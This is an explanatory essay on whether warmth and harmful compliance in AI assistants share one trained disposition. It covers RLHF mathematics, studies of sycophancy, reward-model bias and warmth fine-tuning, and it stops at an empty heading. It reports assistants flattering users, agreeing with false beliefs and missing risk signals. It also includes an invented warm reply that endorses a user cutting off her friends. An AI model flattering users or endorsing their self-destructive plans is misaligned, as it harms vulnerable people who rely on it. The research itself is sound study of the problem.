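# Warmth and harmful compliance in AI assistants: one trained disposition or several?

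## The question and the competing explanations

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for homework, programming and recipes, and also for comfort. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, which found that 33% had used an assistant for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. Developers encourage such emotional and social use by training their assistants to be friendly and caring.

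Some assistants have also gone along with users' plans or beliefs that would damage the users' own lives. In April 2025, OpenAI began to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model three days after releasing it. The update made the model flatter people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also lists "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" among the update's effects. Several families have sued developers, alleging that assistants reinforced delusions or contributed to deaths.

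An AI assistant's warmth and its compliance with harmful requests may both come from one trait, a wish to please instilled by training. They may also be separate habits with separate causes. The answer matters to anyone trying to fix the harmful compliance. If both come from one trait, a safer assistant will probably be colder, which would be worse for people who come to it for comfort. If they are separate, developers can remove the harmful compliance without making the assistant less warm.

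### How an assistant is made

Developers build an assistant by first pretraining a large language model, which means training it on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Predicting well takes more than grammar. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same promotion, for example, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A pretrained model will already play this part crudely if its input looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant.

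The developer then uses supervised fine-tuning, training the model on example prompts paired with good responses written by people or other models. After that, most developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to score well on those predictions. Direct preference optimisation, a common shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparisons. Human preference is one of several training signals. OpenAI describes rating responses for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them, and says the relative weight of these signals shapes the model's behaviour.

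Developers also train a character, a manner of responding that holds across topics. Companies publish little about how they do this. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a public method, tested on three small open models with 11 personas. The researchers write a constitution that describes the character, use it to generate pairs of better and worse answers, and train the model on those preferences. They then have the model write introspective text about its character and fine-tune it on that text.

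A tendency to please could enter at any of these stages, and RLHF, which is usually blamed, may not be the main source. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured flattery and undue agreement after each stage of training in three open models. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already showed at least 92% of the level they had after preference training, and preference training raised the level in only four of nine comparisons. Even if training rewards a single disposition, that disposition need not come from human raters.

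### Warmth, rapport and sycophancy

Warmth is the degree to which an answer leads the user to infer good intent, friendliness and care. Rapport is the sense of closeness and trust that builds between a user and an assistant over one or more conversations. A first reply to a stranger can be very warm even though no rapport exists yet.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, validating or flattering the user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with three conditions, all of which a sycophantic reply must meet. The user gives a cue, such as a belief or a flattering view of themselves; the reply shifts towards that cue; and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Empathy and politeness alone therefore never count as sycophancy. Three annotators who applied the rule to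 48 examples still disagreed on some of them, and their agreement on the final verdict was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Not every researcher draws the line there. *ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced a widely used test of "social sycophancy", which it defines as excessive protection of the user's self-image, either by affirming misguided actions or by withholding a challenge the user needs. One of its scores records whether a reply validates the user emotionally. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this counts warmth itself as sycophancy. In one of its checks, the validation score flagged both replies being compared, and only the score for accepting the user's framing distinguished them. When the researchers varied the style of delivery, the framing score was high for correct replies too. Because a measure of this kind already includes warmth, it will correlate with warmth however the models behave.

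A user adopts a self-destructive framing when they present a harmful belief or plan about their own life as reasonable, for example by saying they will stop treatment because it "isn't really me". Harmful compliance occurs when an assistant endorses such a framing, fails to challenge it or helps the user act on it.

### An invented example

Dana has talked to the same assistant most evenings for two months, and she trusts it. One night she writes that she has decided to stop seeing her friends because they exhaust her and only the assistant understands her.

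A warm answer that endorses the plan might read: "That sounds like a hard decision, and I'm proud of you for making it. You deserve peace, and you know I'm always here."

A warm answer can also challenge her: "I'm glad you told me. It sounds like these weeks have worn you out. But I don't think dropping everyone will give you the rest you need. Is there one friend you'd still want to call on a bad day?"

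A cold answer can also challenge her: "Cutting off all your friends is a bad idea. Isolation often makes low mood worse. Keep up regular contact with some of them."

The two warm answers show Dana similar care, but one endorses her plan and the other challenges it. The third answer also challenges the plan but seems to show less care for her. A fourth could endorse the plan coldly ("Fine. Block their numbers."). Nothing in the language itself links warmth to compliance, and a capable model can produce any of the four. The question is whether training has linked them, so that an assistant pushed towards a warmer tone also becomes more likely to endorse the plan.

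### Three ways of going along

Dana could make three different kinds of request. She could ask the assistant to agree with a false claim, such as that psychologists have shown friendship has no effect on health. She could ask it to approve her reading of her situation and the plan that follows from it. Or she could ask it to write the messages that end each friendship.

Factual errors are the easiest to study because the correct answers are known. A researcher adds mistaken beliefs to questions and counts how often the model's answers agree with them.

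Interpretations and plans can't be checked against a known correct answer. The assistant cannot know whether Dana's friends really drain her, and leaving a circle of friends is the right choice for some people. Researchers must rely on human judgement or build comparisons that don't need a correct answer. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) makes such a comparison with six commercial models. The user is confident about a premature decision, the facts stay the same, and only the emotional expression changes. Any difference in endorsement must then come from the emotion.

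Helping with openly harmful requests is different again, because developers train models directly to refuse them. The usual tests use blatant requests, such as asking for help with a crime. A model can refuse them all and still write Dana's farewell messages, because that request looks like an ordinary writing task.

There is already some evidence that one of these behaviours can change without the others. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that models trained for warmth agreed with more false beliefs but refused harmful requests about as often as before. Evidence about one way of going along therefore can't simply be applied to another. This is a problem because agreement with false facts is the easiest kind to measure, while Dana's case involves a plan.

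### What a single disposition would predict

The single-disposition hypothesis is that warmth and harmful compliance come from one trained tendency, and that changing one therefore changes the other. It implies four predictions.

1. Raising warmth raises harmful compliance. If a developer makes a model warmer and changes nothing else, it should endorse more plans like Dana's.
2. Warmth and harmful compliance share an internal representation. A model processes text as long lists of numbers, its activations, and researchers can often find a direction among those numbers that goes with a trait. Adding or subtracting that direction, which researchers call steering, shows how behaviour changes. Steering a model away from warmth should also make it less compliant.
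3. Compliance grows with rapport when the content stays the same. Dana's message, word for word, should win approval more often after two months of friendly talk than from a stranger.
4. Training one away costs the other. A developer who trains a model to challenge harmful plans should end up with a colder model, and one who trains for coolness should get more challenges.

These predictions assume that training for warmth changes nothing else, which is hard to achieve because any further training can damage a model. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary chat data without any warm rewriting, and reliability fell about as much as with the warm version, or more. A test of warmth therefore needs that kind of neutral comparison. It also needs to keep the content of the conversations the same.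 People probably confide worse things to an assistant they trust, so harmful replies could become more common in close relationships even if rapport had no effect on the model.

### Separate tendencies with a shared reward

Suppose a shop pays its staff according to customer ratings. The staff may learn to smile and to avoid mentioning that a kettle leaks. Both habits raise the ratings, so both will be common in that shop, but a manager could stop the second without affecting the first.

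Training could work on assistants in the same way. People may like both warm answers and answers that agree with them, and a model that learns from their preferences would pick up both traits. Warmth and compliance would then go together across models because the models had similar training, but changing one trait within a model should leave the other mostly unchanged. Steering a model toward warmth should barely change its advice about Dana's friends, and well-chosen training examples should produce a model that is warm and still challenges the user. Training a model to be warmer would raise compliance only if the warm examples also happened to be agreeable.

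*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives this account some support. It reports distinct directions inside the models for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. Steering along one direction mostly left the other behaviours unchanged. This evidence is indirect, however, because lavish praise is not quite the same as warmth, and agreeing that 18 minus 12 is 5 is very different from approving of someone's isolation.

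### Persona drift

Persona drift occurs when a model moves away from its trained assistant character during a conversation. If Marks and colleagues are right that the Assistant is one of many characters a model can simulate, a long, intense conversation might pull the model into another character, such as a devoted companion who needs Dana as much as Dana needs it.

On the single-disposition hypothesis, the assistant that endorses Dana's plan is overdoing what it was trained to do. On the rival drift account, it has stopped being the character the developer trained. Harmful replies should then become more common as the model moves away from that character, and keeping the model close to it should prevent them without making the model cold. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) report in *The Assistant Axis* that emotionally vulnerable messages move models away from the Assistant end of the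 scale. That end is associated with friendliness and kindness, and models there very rarely give harmful replies.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart because a devoted companion is also warm, perhaps warmer than the Assistant, so warmth and compliance could rise together during drift. Seeing both rise in a long conversation therefore won't decide between the accounts. It would help to know whether a very warm model that stays in character as the Assistant still endorses the plan.

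### Failing to recognise risk, or to act on it

The last competing explanation is that an assistant may miss the danger in what a user writes, or notice it and do too little. This has little to do with pleasing anyone, but the user can easily mistake the reply for approval. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and says they can drive around the clock. The model may not recognize the danger, or may treat the remark as playful, and its curious questions then reinforce the idea. The company also says that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, because parts of the safety training may degrade.

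Peart and colleagues tested something close to this. With mental health support workers, they scripted a conversation of 21 user messages about everyday things like cooking and texting a friend, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. They put the signs either all in the last message or one in every fifth message. Two of the support workers had decided beforehand how strongly the assistant should respond. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met that standard in 26–59% of conversations when the signs came together and in only 3–6% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 97% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 68% to 59%.

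These figures fit both parts of the rival explanation. When the signs appeared together, every model suggested some kind of support in at least 94% of its replies, so the four weaker models had generally noticed the distress but responded too mildly. When the signs were spread out, some replies also missed the distress. Grok 4.3 didn't acknowledge it in 57% of those conversations, compared with 1% when the signs appeared together. Sycophancy isn't needed to explain these results, because the scripted user mostly asked for help with small tasks and mentioned the trouble in passing. For the same reason, the experiment can't show that missed risk explains why an assistant would applaud a plan like Dana's.

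Recognizing that a user is at risk is also not enough to make a model's reply safe. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied how eight models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Risky replies came mainly from inattention to the disclosure, along with refusals to engage. Telling the models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more without reliably making their replies safer. Giving them a response protocol written by clinicians made their replies safer.

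If assistants comply with harmful requests because they fail to recognize the risk, a cold assistant should fail about as often as a warm one, and failures should depend on how clearly the user states the risk. Training a model to connect warning signs across a conversation should help even if its tone stays the same. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% after such training. The company did not report whether warmth changed.

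All of these accounts can explain trouble in long, intimate conversations, the setting for many of the worrying stories. A long conversation builds rapport, gives the model time to drift from its character and spreads out the warning signs. One way to distinguish the accounts would be to put Dana's message at the end of two months of talk about spreadsheets. There would be little rapport and the model would have had little reason to drift, so if it still approved of her plan more often than it would on the first day, the length of the conversation would be the more likely cause.

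## How training on human preferences can reward agreement

RLHF can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in an assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which this happens. Their argument follows the order of training, from raters' comparisons to the reward model to the assistant.

### What a reward model learns from comparisons

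Let x stand for the user's message and y for a reply to it. A rater sees two replies, y and y′, and chooses one. P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that the rater chooses y. The reward model gives each reply a number, r(x, y), and developers usually fit these numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

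Here exp(t) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power t. The function σ turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. Replies with equal rewards each win half the time, and a reply whose reward is 0.4 higher wins about 60% of the time. So if raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one 60% of the time, the reward model will learn to score the agreeing reply about 0.4 higher.

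Shapira and colleagues track agreement with A(x, y), which is 1 if the reply endorses the stance in the user's message and 0 if it doesn't. A doesn't depend on whether the stance is true or wise, so it would be 1 for a reply that endorses Dana's plan to drop her friends. They measure sycophancy more narrowly, as the average of A over messages that convey something false.

A reward model can learn to score agreement differently from correction only from mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees and the other corrects. If P is the probability that the agreeing reply wins, its log-odds of winning are ln(P / (1 − P)). When these log-odds average above zero across the mixed pairs for a message, agreeing replies get a higher reward on average. This holds exactly if the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce the raters' choices. If the formula fits imperfectly, it still holds as long as the average is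 large compared with the errors.

Agreeing replies can win most comparisons against a correction and still have a lower average reward, because a heavy defeat moves the log-odds more than a narrow win does. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing reply in 54% of comparisons, but the average reward for agreeing replies is slightly below the correction's.

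Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might prefer replies that agree with the user. Such replies may feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief, or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief as the user. If raters prefer these replies because they feel supportive, they are rewarding something close to warmth, and agreement along with it. Shared belief has nothing to do with warmth, but because of it the researchers conjecture that raters prefer agreement more strongly when they wrote the user's message themselves.

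### What training does with the reward

Write π₀(y | x) for the probability that the assistant gives reply y to message x before this stage of training. This is the base policy. The developer looks for new probabilities, π(y | x), that make the following as large as possible:

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The developer chooses the number β, which sets how much reward counts relative to staying close to the base policy. When β is small, the penalty for departing from the base policy is large and the model changes little, but as β grows, reward comes to count for almost everything.

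This problem has an exact solution:

πβ(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Training multiplies the old probability of each reply by exp(βr), a weight that grows exponentially with the reward r. Dividing by Z(x), the average weight over the base policy's replies, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised picture, training only changes how often the model gives replies it could already give.

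The paper gives no worked example, but invented numbers can illustrate the formula. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the assistant agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Agreeing replies get a reward of 1.0 and corrections get 0.6, a gap that corresponds to a 60% preference for agreement.

At β = 2, an agreeing reply has a weight of exp(2.0), or 7.39, and a correction has a weight of exp(1.2), or 3.32. Multiplying by the old probabilities gives 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 for agreement and 0.8 × 3.32 = 2.66 for correction. Z is the sum of the unrounded products, 4.13. Agreement now makes up 1.48 / 4.13 of the replies, about 36%. The same steps give 65% at β = 5 and 93% at β = 10, even though the raters' preference stays at a mild 60%.

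The central theorem generalises this. Let g(x, y) be any measurable feature of a reply, such as whether it agrees, how long it is or how warm it sounds. Then:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z(x)

Cov is the covariance across the base policy's replies. It is positive if replies with more of the feature tend to have larger weights. Since Z is always positive, training increases a behaviour exactly when this covariance is positive.

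For a yes-or-no behaviour such as agreement, the covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the share of base replies that agree, m₁ is the average weight of those replies and m₀ is the average weight of the rest. In the worked example at β = 2, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.39 − 3.32) ≈ 0.65. Dividing this by the average weight of all replies, 4.13, gives 0.16, which is the rise in agreement from 20% to 36%.

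Because of the factor p(1 − p), the effect of a reward gap depends on how often the assistant agreed before training. If it had agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward gap at β = 5 would raise that to 7%, not 65%. The theorem also can't explain agreement that existed before preference training. Yang and colleagues found that this was most of the agreement in the three open models they followed.

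Stronger training can reverse the effect of weaker training, because the difference in average reward determines the direction only when training is weak. Suppose agreeing replies always earn 1, while one in twenty corrections is superb and earns 3, and the rest earn 0. At β = 1, the average weights are 2.72 for agreement and 1.95 for correction, so agreement grows. At β = 2, they are 7.39 and 21.1, so agreement shrinks, because the rare superb corrections now make up most of the average weight for correction.

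### Testing the theory on real reward models

Shapira and colleagues then checked how often public reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions from a test set released with *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). In some, the user tentatively suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges an answer the model has already given. For each message, Shapira's team generated 64 replies with instructions to support the user's stance and 64 with instructions to be accurate. They then scored the replies with three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons.

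The agreeing replies had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of the messages. For the rest, the reward favoured correction, so an assistant trained on it should become less sycophantic on those messages. That share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had well over ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

To test whether the gap predicts behaviour, the researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger N acts like a larger β. As N grew, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often where the reward favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. These results match the theory, but the test is partly circular because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the replies, though the replies used to measure the gap came from a different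 model. The researchers also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

The mathematics assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and real training has neither. A more important weakness here is that the experiments didn't control for sentiment or length. An instruction to support the user changes the tone of a reply as well as its verdict, and Shapira and colleagues point out that the reward models may have scored the agreeing replies higher for their encouraging style. Some of the measured reward for agreement could therefore be reward for warmth. The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification, but doesn't test it.

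### Whether raters favour agreement

The theory depends on raters tending to favour agreement, and the best-known evidence that they do is the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues that supplied the test questions. Others had already suspected that human feedback encourages sycophancy, and Sharma and colleagues looked for evidence in the comparisons themselves. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful of two answers, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being chosen, with the other features held constant.

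Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone predicted more. People also tended to prefer truthful answers. The regression treated empathy, friendliness and politeness as separate features, so a kind tone doesn't fully explain the advantage of agreement. That advantage was modest, as no single feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. A preference of 56% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, which would bring agreement to about 45% at β = 5 in the worked example.

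"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, so much of the apparent preference for agreement came from low scores for unexplained corrections. For the hardest misconceptions, however, the agreeing answer still scored higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. Human raters also preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

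Best-of-N sampling against this reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy the researchers measured, while reinforcement learning against it increased some kinds. These mixed results are consistent with the theorem, under which whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the message and on the replies the model starts with.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, returned to the question with more data and a stricter measure in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They objected that agreement is often right, as when a user says something true. Their automated grader therefore classifies the user's claim as valid or not, then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It flags inappropriate agreement when an answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting.

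They graded 41,783 instances from three datasets. HH-RLHF is the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, who compare two models' answers. Community Alignment, designed to capture diverse values, has annotators in five countries choose among four answers. The table compares each preferred answer with an answer it beat.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap, in points | Gap for inappropriate agreement |
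|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Preferred answers were more agreeable in all three datasets, but often in cases where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The gaps for inappropriate agreement were much smaller. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple claim that raters teach models to flatter. The near-zero result for Community Alignment also counts against Cheng's (2026) position paper, *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, which argues that asking raters "which is better?" produces sycophancy however much data developers collect.

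Even so, a preference for agreement that looks negligible across a whole dataset could be large enough for training to amplify. In most pairs, the grader flagged both answers or neither for inappropriate agreement, and by Shapira and colleagues' argument these ties give the reward model no information about agreement. In the pairs where the grader flagged exactly one answer, raters preferred the flagged answer about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is close to the 60% in the worked example. The comparison is rough, because the flagged answers may have been better in other ways, and nobody trained a model on these data to test the effect.

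Claims about morality and relationships come closest to Dana's situation, and the datasets differ sharply on them. When such a claim was invalid, preferred answers were more agreeable by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but less agreeable by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. When Community Alignment users expressed unsupported beliefs about themselves, the preferred answers were less agreeable by 7.7 points. In Chatbot Arena, people vote on answers to their own messages, so its large gap fits the conjecture that raters favor agreement more when they wrote the message themselves. The datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions, any of which could produce the same pattern.

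The grader is a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The full grading procedure matched a human majority on 92% of 299 test items. When two other models also graded the Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF pairs, the three models often disagreed about which answer in a pair was more agreeable, with agreement of 0.29–0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they agreed on the direction of the overall gap in every dataset, so the direction is more trustworthy than the exact sizes.

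### Automated judges told to value kindness

Reward can also come from a language model, instead of people, grading each answer against a written rubric. A rubric meant to reward kindness might unintentionally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B.

They searched a catalogue of 3,602 values for those most likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers, and kept 20, including empathy, supportiveness, courtesy and social harmony. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked Claude Opus to write a rubric for each value, then paired it with a rubric that prioritised the opposite. They trained a separate copy of the model on each of the 40 rubrics. Each copy wrote several answers to each prompt, the judge scored them from 1 to 5, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

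After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for the models trained on the opposite rubrics. The difference of 2.95 points was small but had the same sign for all 20 values. It also grew during training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, as one would expect if optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of cases. Placing a profile of the user before the question had a larger effect in the study.

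Supportiveness had the largest difference, 5.98 points. Under its rubric, the judge is meant to reward answers that "validate their views" and penalise those that challenge the user. The social harmony rubric favours answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Because these rubrics explicitly reward agreement and their opposites reward criticism, comparing each rubric with its opposite can't show what happens when a developer rewards only a warm tone.

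The empathy rubric comes closer, because it rewards validating the user's feelings and has no criterion about endorsing their beliefs. The model trained on it still agreed inappropriately more often than the model trained on the opposite rubric, which put accuracy ahead of comfort. But of the 20 models trained on opposite rubrics, this accuracy-first model was the only one that agreed inappropriately more often than the neutral model.

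The researchers chose the 20 values because they expected them to cause trouble, so the result can't show how often ordinary rubrics do. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, the direction of the difference varied by value. One of the random values was "clinical precision". Its opposite rubric rewards warmth and emotional resonance over exactness without requiring agreement, yet the model trained on it agreed inappropriately more often than the model trained for precision. This is only a hint that rewarding warmth can increase agreement, since the precision rubric could have produced the difference by itself.

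### Two rewarded traits, or one

The theorem applies to warmth as well as agreement, so training will increase both if raters reward them. The withdrawn GPT-4o update would fit this pattern, since OpenAI blamed the update's problems partly on giving too much weight to users' short-term reactions.

The formula allows the two traits to stay entirely separate inside the model. Suppose that before training, half of a model's replies are warm, 20% agree with the user, and warm and cold replies agree equally often. Raters give a reply 0.4 more reward if it is warm and another 0.4 if it agrees. After training at β = 5, 88% of replies are warm and 65% agree. Warm and cold replies still agree equally often, because the reward for each trait multiplies a reply's weight independently. If the developer removed the reward for agreement and trained again from the same starting point, the model would be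 just as warm but would agree only 20% of the time.

The outcome changes if warmth and agreement are already linked before training. Suppose 30% of the warm replies agree and 10% of the cold ones do, which is again 20% overall, and suppose raters reward warmth alone. At β = 5, 88% of replies are warm, as before, and agreement rises to 28%, as the single-disposition hypothesis predicts. The link was already in the model, perhaps because friendly people in its training text often agree with each other, and rewarding warmth only made it more visible. The link is also loose, so agreement can't exceed 30% in this example, however hard the developer trains. Training makes warm replies more common without making them more likely to agree.

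Real training may exceed that ceiling. The mathematics treats each message separately, as if the developer could set the probability of every reply to Dana without affecting replies to anyone else. A real model uses the same parameters for every message, so rewarding it for encouraging a nervous poet could change how it responds to Dana's plan. How far the change spreads depends on what the network has learned to treat as similar. If it handles comforting someone and taking their side in much the same way, rewarding one will strengthen the other, even if raters distinguish them perfectly. The covariance in the theorem doesn't reflect this overlap, because it describes only the replies and their rewards.

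## Experiments that train or prompt models to be warmer

The most direct test of whether comforting people and taking their side are linked inside a model is to train it to be warmer, change as little else as possible, and count how often it goes along with users. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did this with five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). Their 2025 preprint of the same study gives separate results for each model.

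### Rewriting replies to be warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues expected a link because people often soften or omit the truth to keep a relationship pleasant. If warm language and accommodating behaviour go together in human writing, a model trained on that language could learn the behaviour too.

They started from a public collection of about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had donated. After filtering out unsuitable material, they sorted the conversations into types, including factual questions, coding, requests for advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused, and sampled equally from each. The sample contained 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They then instructed GPT-4o to rewrite every reply as if it came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend" while preserving the facts and meaning.

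The researchers instructed GPT-4o to use empathy, reassurance, informal language and the word "we", and to validate the user's feelings. In practice, validating a feeling can come close to endorsing a belief. For example, Dana could easily hear "Of course they exhaust you", a comment on her feelings, as support for her plan. The rewritten replies may therefore have expressed some agreement as well as warmth, and the researchers compared only 50 of them with the originals.

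The researchers fine-tuned two Llama models (with 8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. They scored a reply's warmth by using GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how much more likely the reply was to follow words such as "My friend said" than words such as "The stranger said". Human raters also found the new replies warmer. The scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested each model after two passes.

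### More errors, especially after sad messages

The test used questions with known answers, 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), and 125 about conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the replies. On a sample of 235, its marks matched one researcher's 90% of the time and another's 86% of the time.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the question set, and warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was largest for medicine (8.6 points) and smallest for general knowledge (4.9 points). Asked whether Denver's airport hides a secret headquarters for an elite, the warm Llama-8B called the idea fascinating, if speculative, and encouraged the user to "keep exploring".

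Ibrahim and colleagues then added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." In their preprint, the warm models' error rate on these questions was 11.0 percentage points higher than the original models'. Only part of that gap reflects sycophancy, because the warm models' error rate was also 7.6 points higher when the user stated no belief, as in a question about who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. Only about 3.4 points therefore depended on having a belief to agree with.

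Other versions of the test added a personal remark to the question. Sadness had the largest effect, with a gap of 11.9 points between warm and original models after remarks like "I'm feeling down about everything lately". Expressing anger or happiness, or saying that a lot depended on the answer, made no significant difference. Expressing admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.2 points.

These averages combine models with very different results. The table shows how many points warmth training added to each model's error rate, using the preprint's figures averaged across the question sets.

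| Model | Plain question | With sadness | With a false belief | False belief and sadness | False belief and closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 | 8.3 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 | 14.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 | 17.4 |

The effect of sadness came from the two Llama models and Qwen-32B. In GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the gap was smaller for questions with only a sad remark added than for plain questions. Adding only a false belief widened the gap in three models but not in Llama-70B or Mistral-Small. The abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, but GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the study, never came close to that range in these averages.

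A single tendency to please explains only part of this pattern. It fits the worst results, which came when sad users stated false beliefs, since a wrong answer could please them. But most of the extra errors appeared even when users stated no belief, so warmth training must also have changed something else, perhaps how carefully the models answered.

### Whether warmth caused the errors

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the errors. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, the warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies tended to contain more errors. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still added 6.99 points to the error rate.

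The most informative check was to train three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations, which GPT-4o had rewritten to be "concise, direct, and information-focused". The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Training on these conversations therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

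Cold replies are not a neutral baseline, however, because an instruction to deliver information clearly and efficiently could improve accuracy by itself. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, and their study lacks a comparison with the original, unaltered replies. In Shi and colleagues' similar test, warm data did no more damage than ordinary chat. Both findings could be right if a chatty style reduces accuracy whether or not it is warm.

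Prompting avoids the problem because it doesn't change the model's parameters. The researchers gave three of the original models a system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the conversation starts, with the same advice on how to sound warm. The losses in accuracy were smaller and less consistent than after fine-tuning. The preprint has figures for two of the models. Qwen-32B's accuracy fell by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. Llama-70B's accuracy rose by 4.4 points on plain questions and barely changed when the user stated a false belief. It fell clearly only when the user also expressed sadness (by 3.7 points) or anger (by 3.5 points).

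Qwen-32B's result is some of the better evidence for a link between warmth and agreement, because the model was only prompted, not retrained, and its loss of accuracy more than doubled when the user stated a belief it could agree with. Llama-70B mostly kept its accuracy under the same instruction, so the strength of the link, whatever its cause, depends on the model.

### Refusing harmful requests

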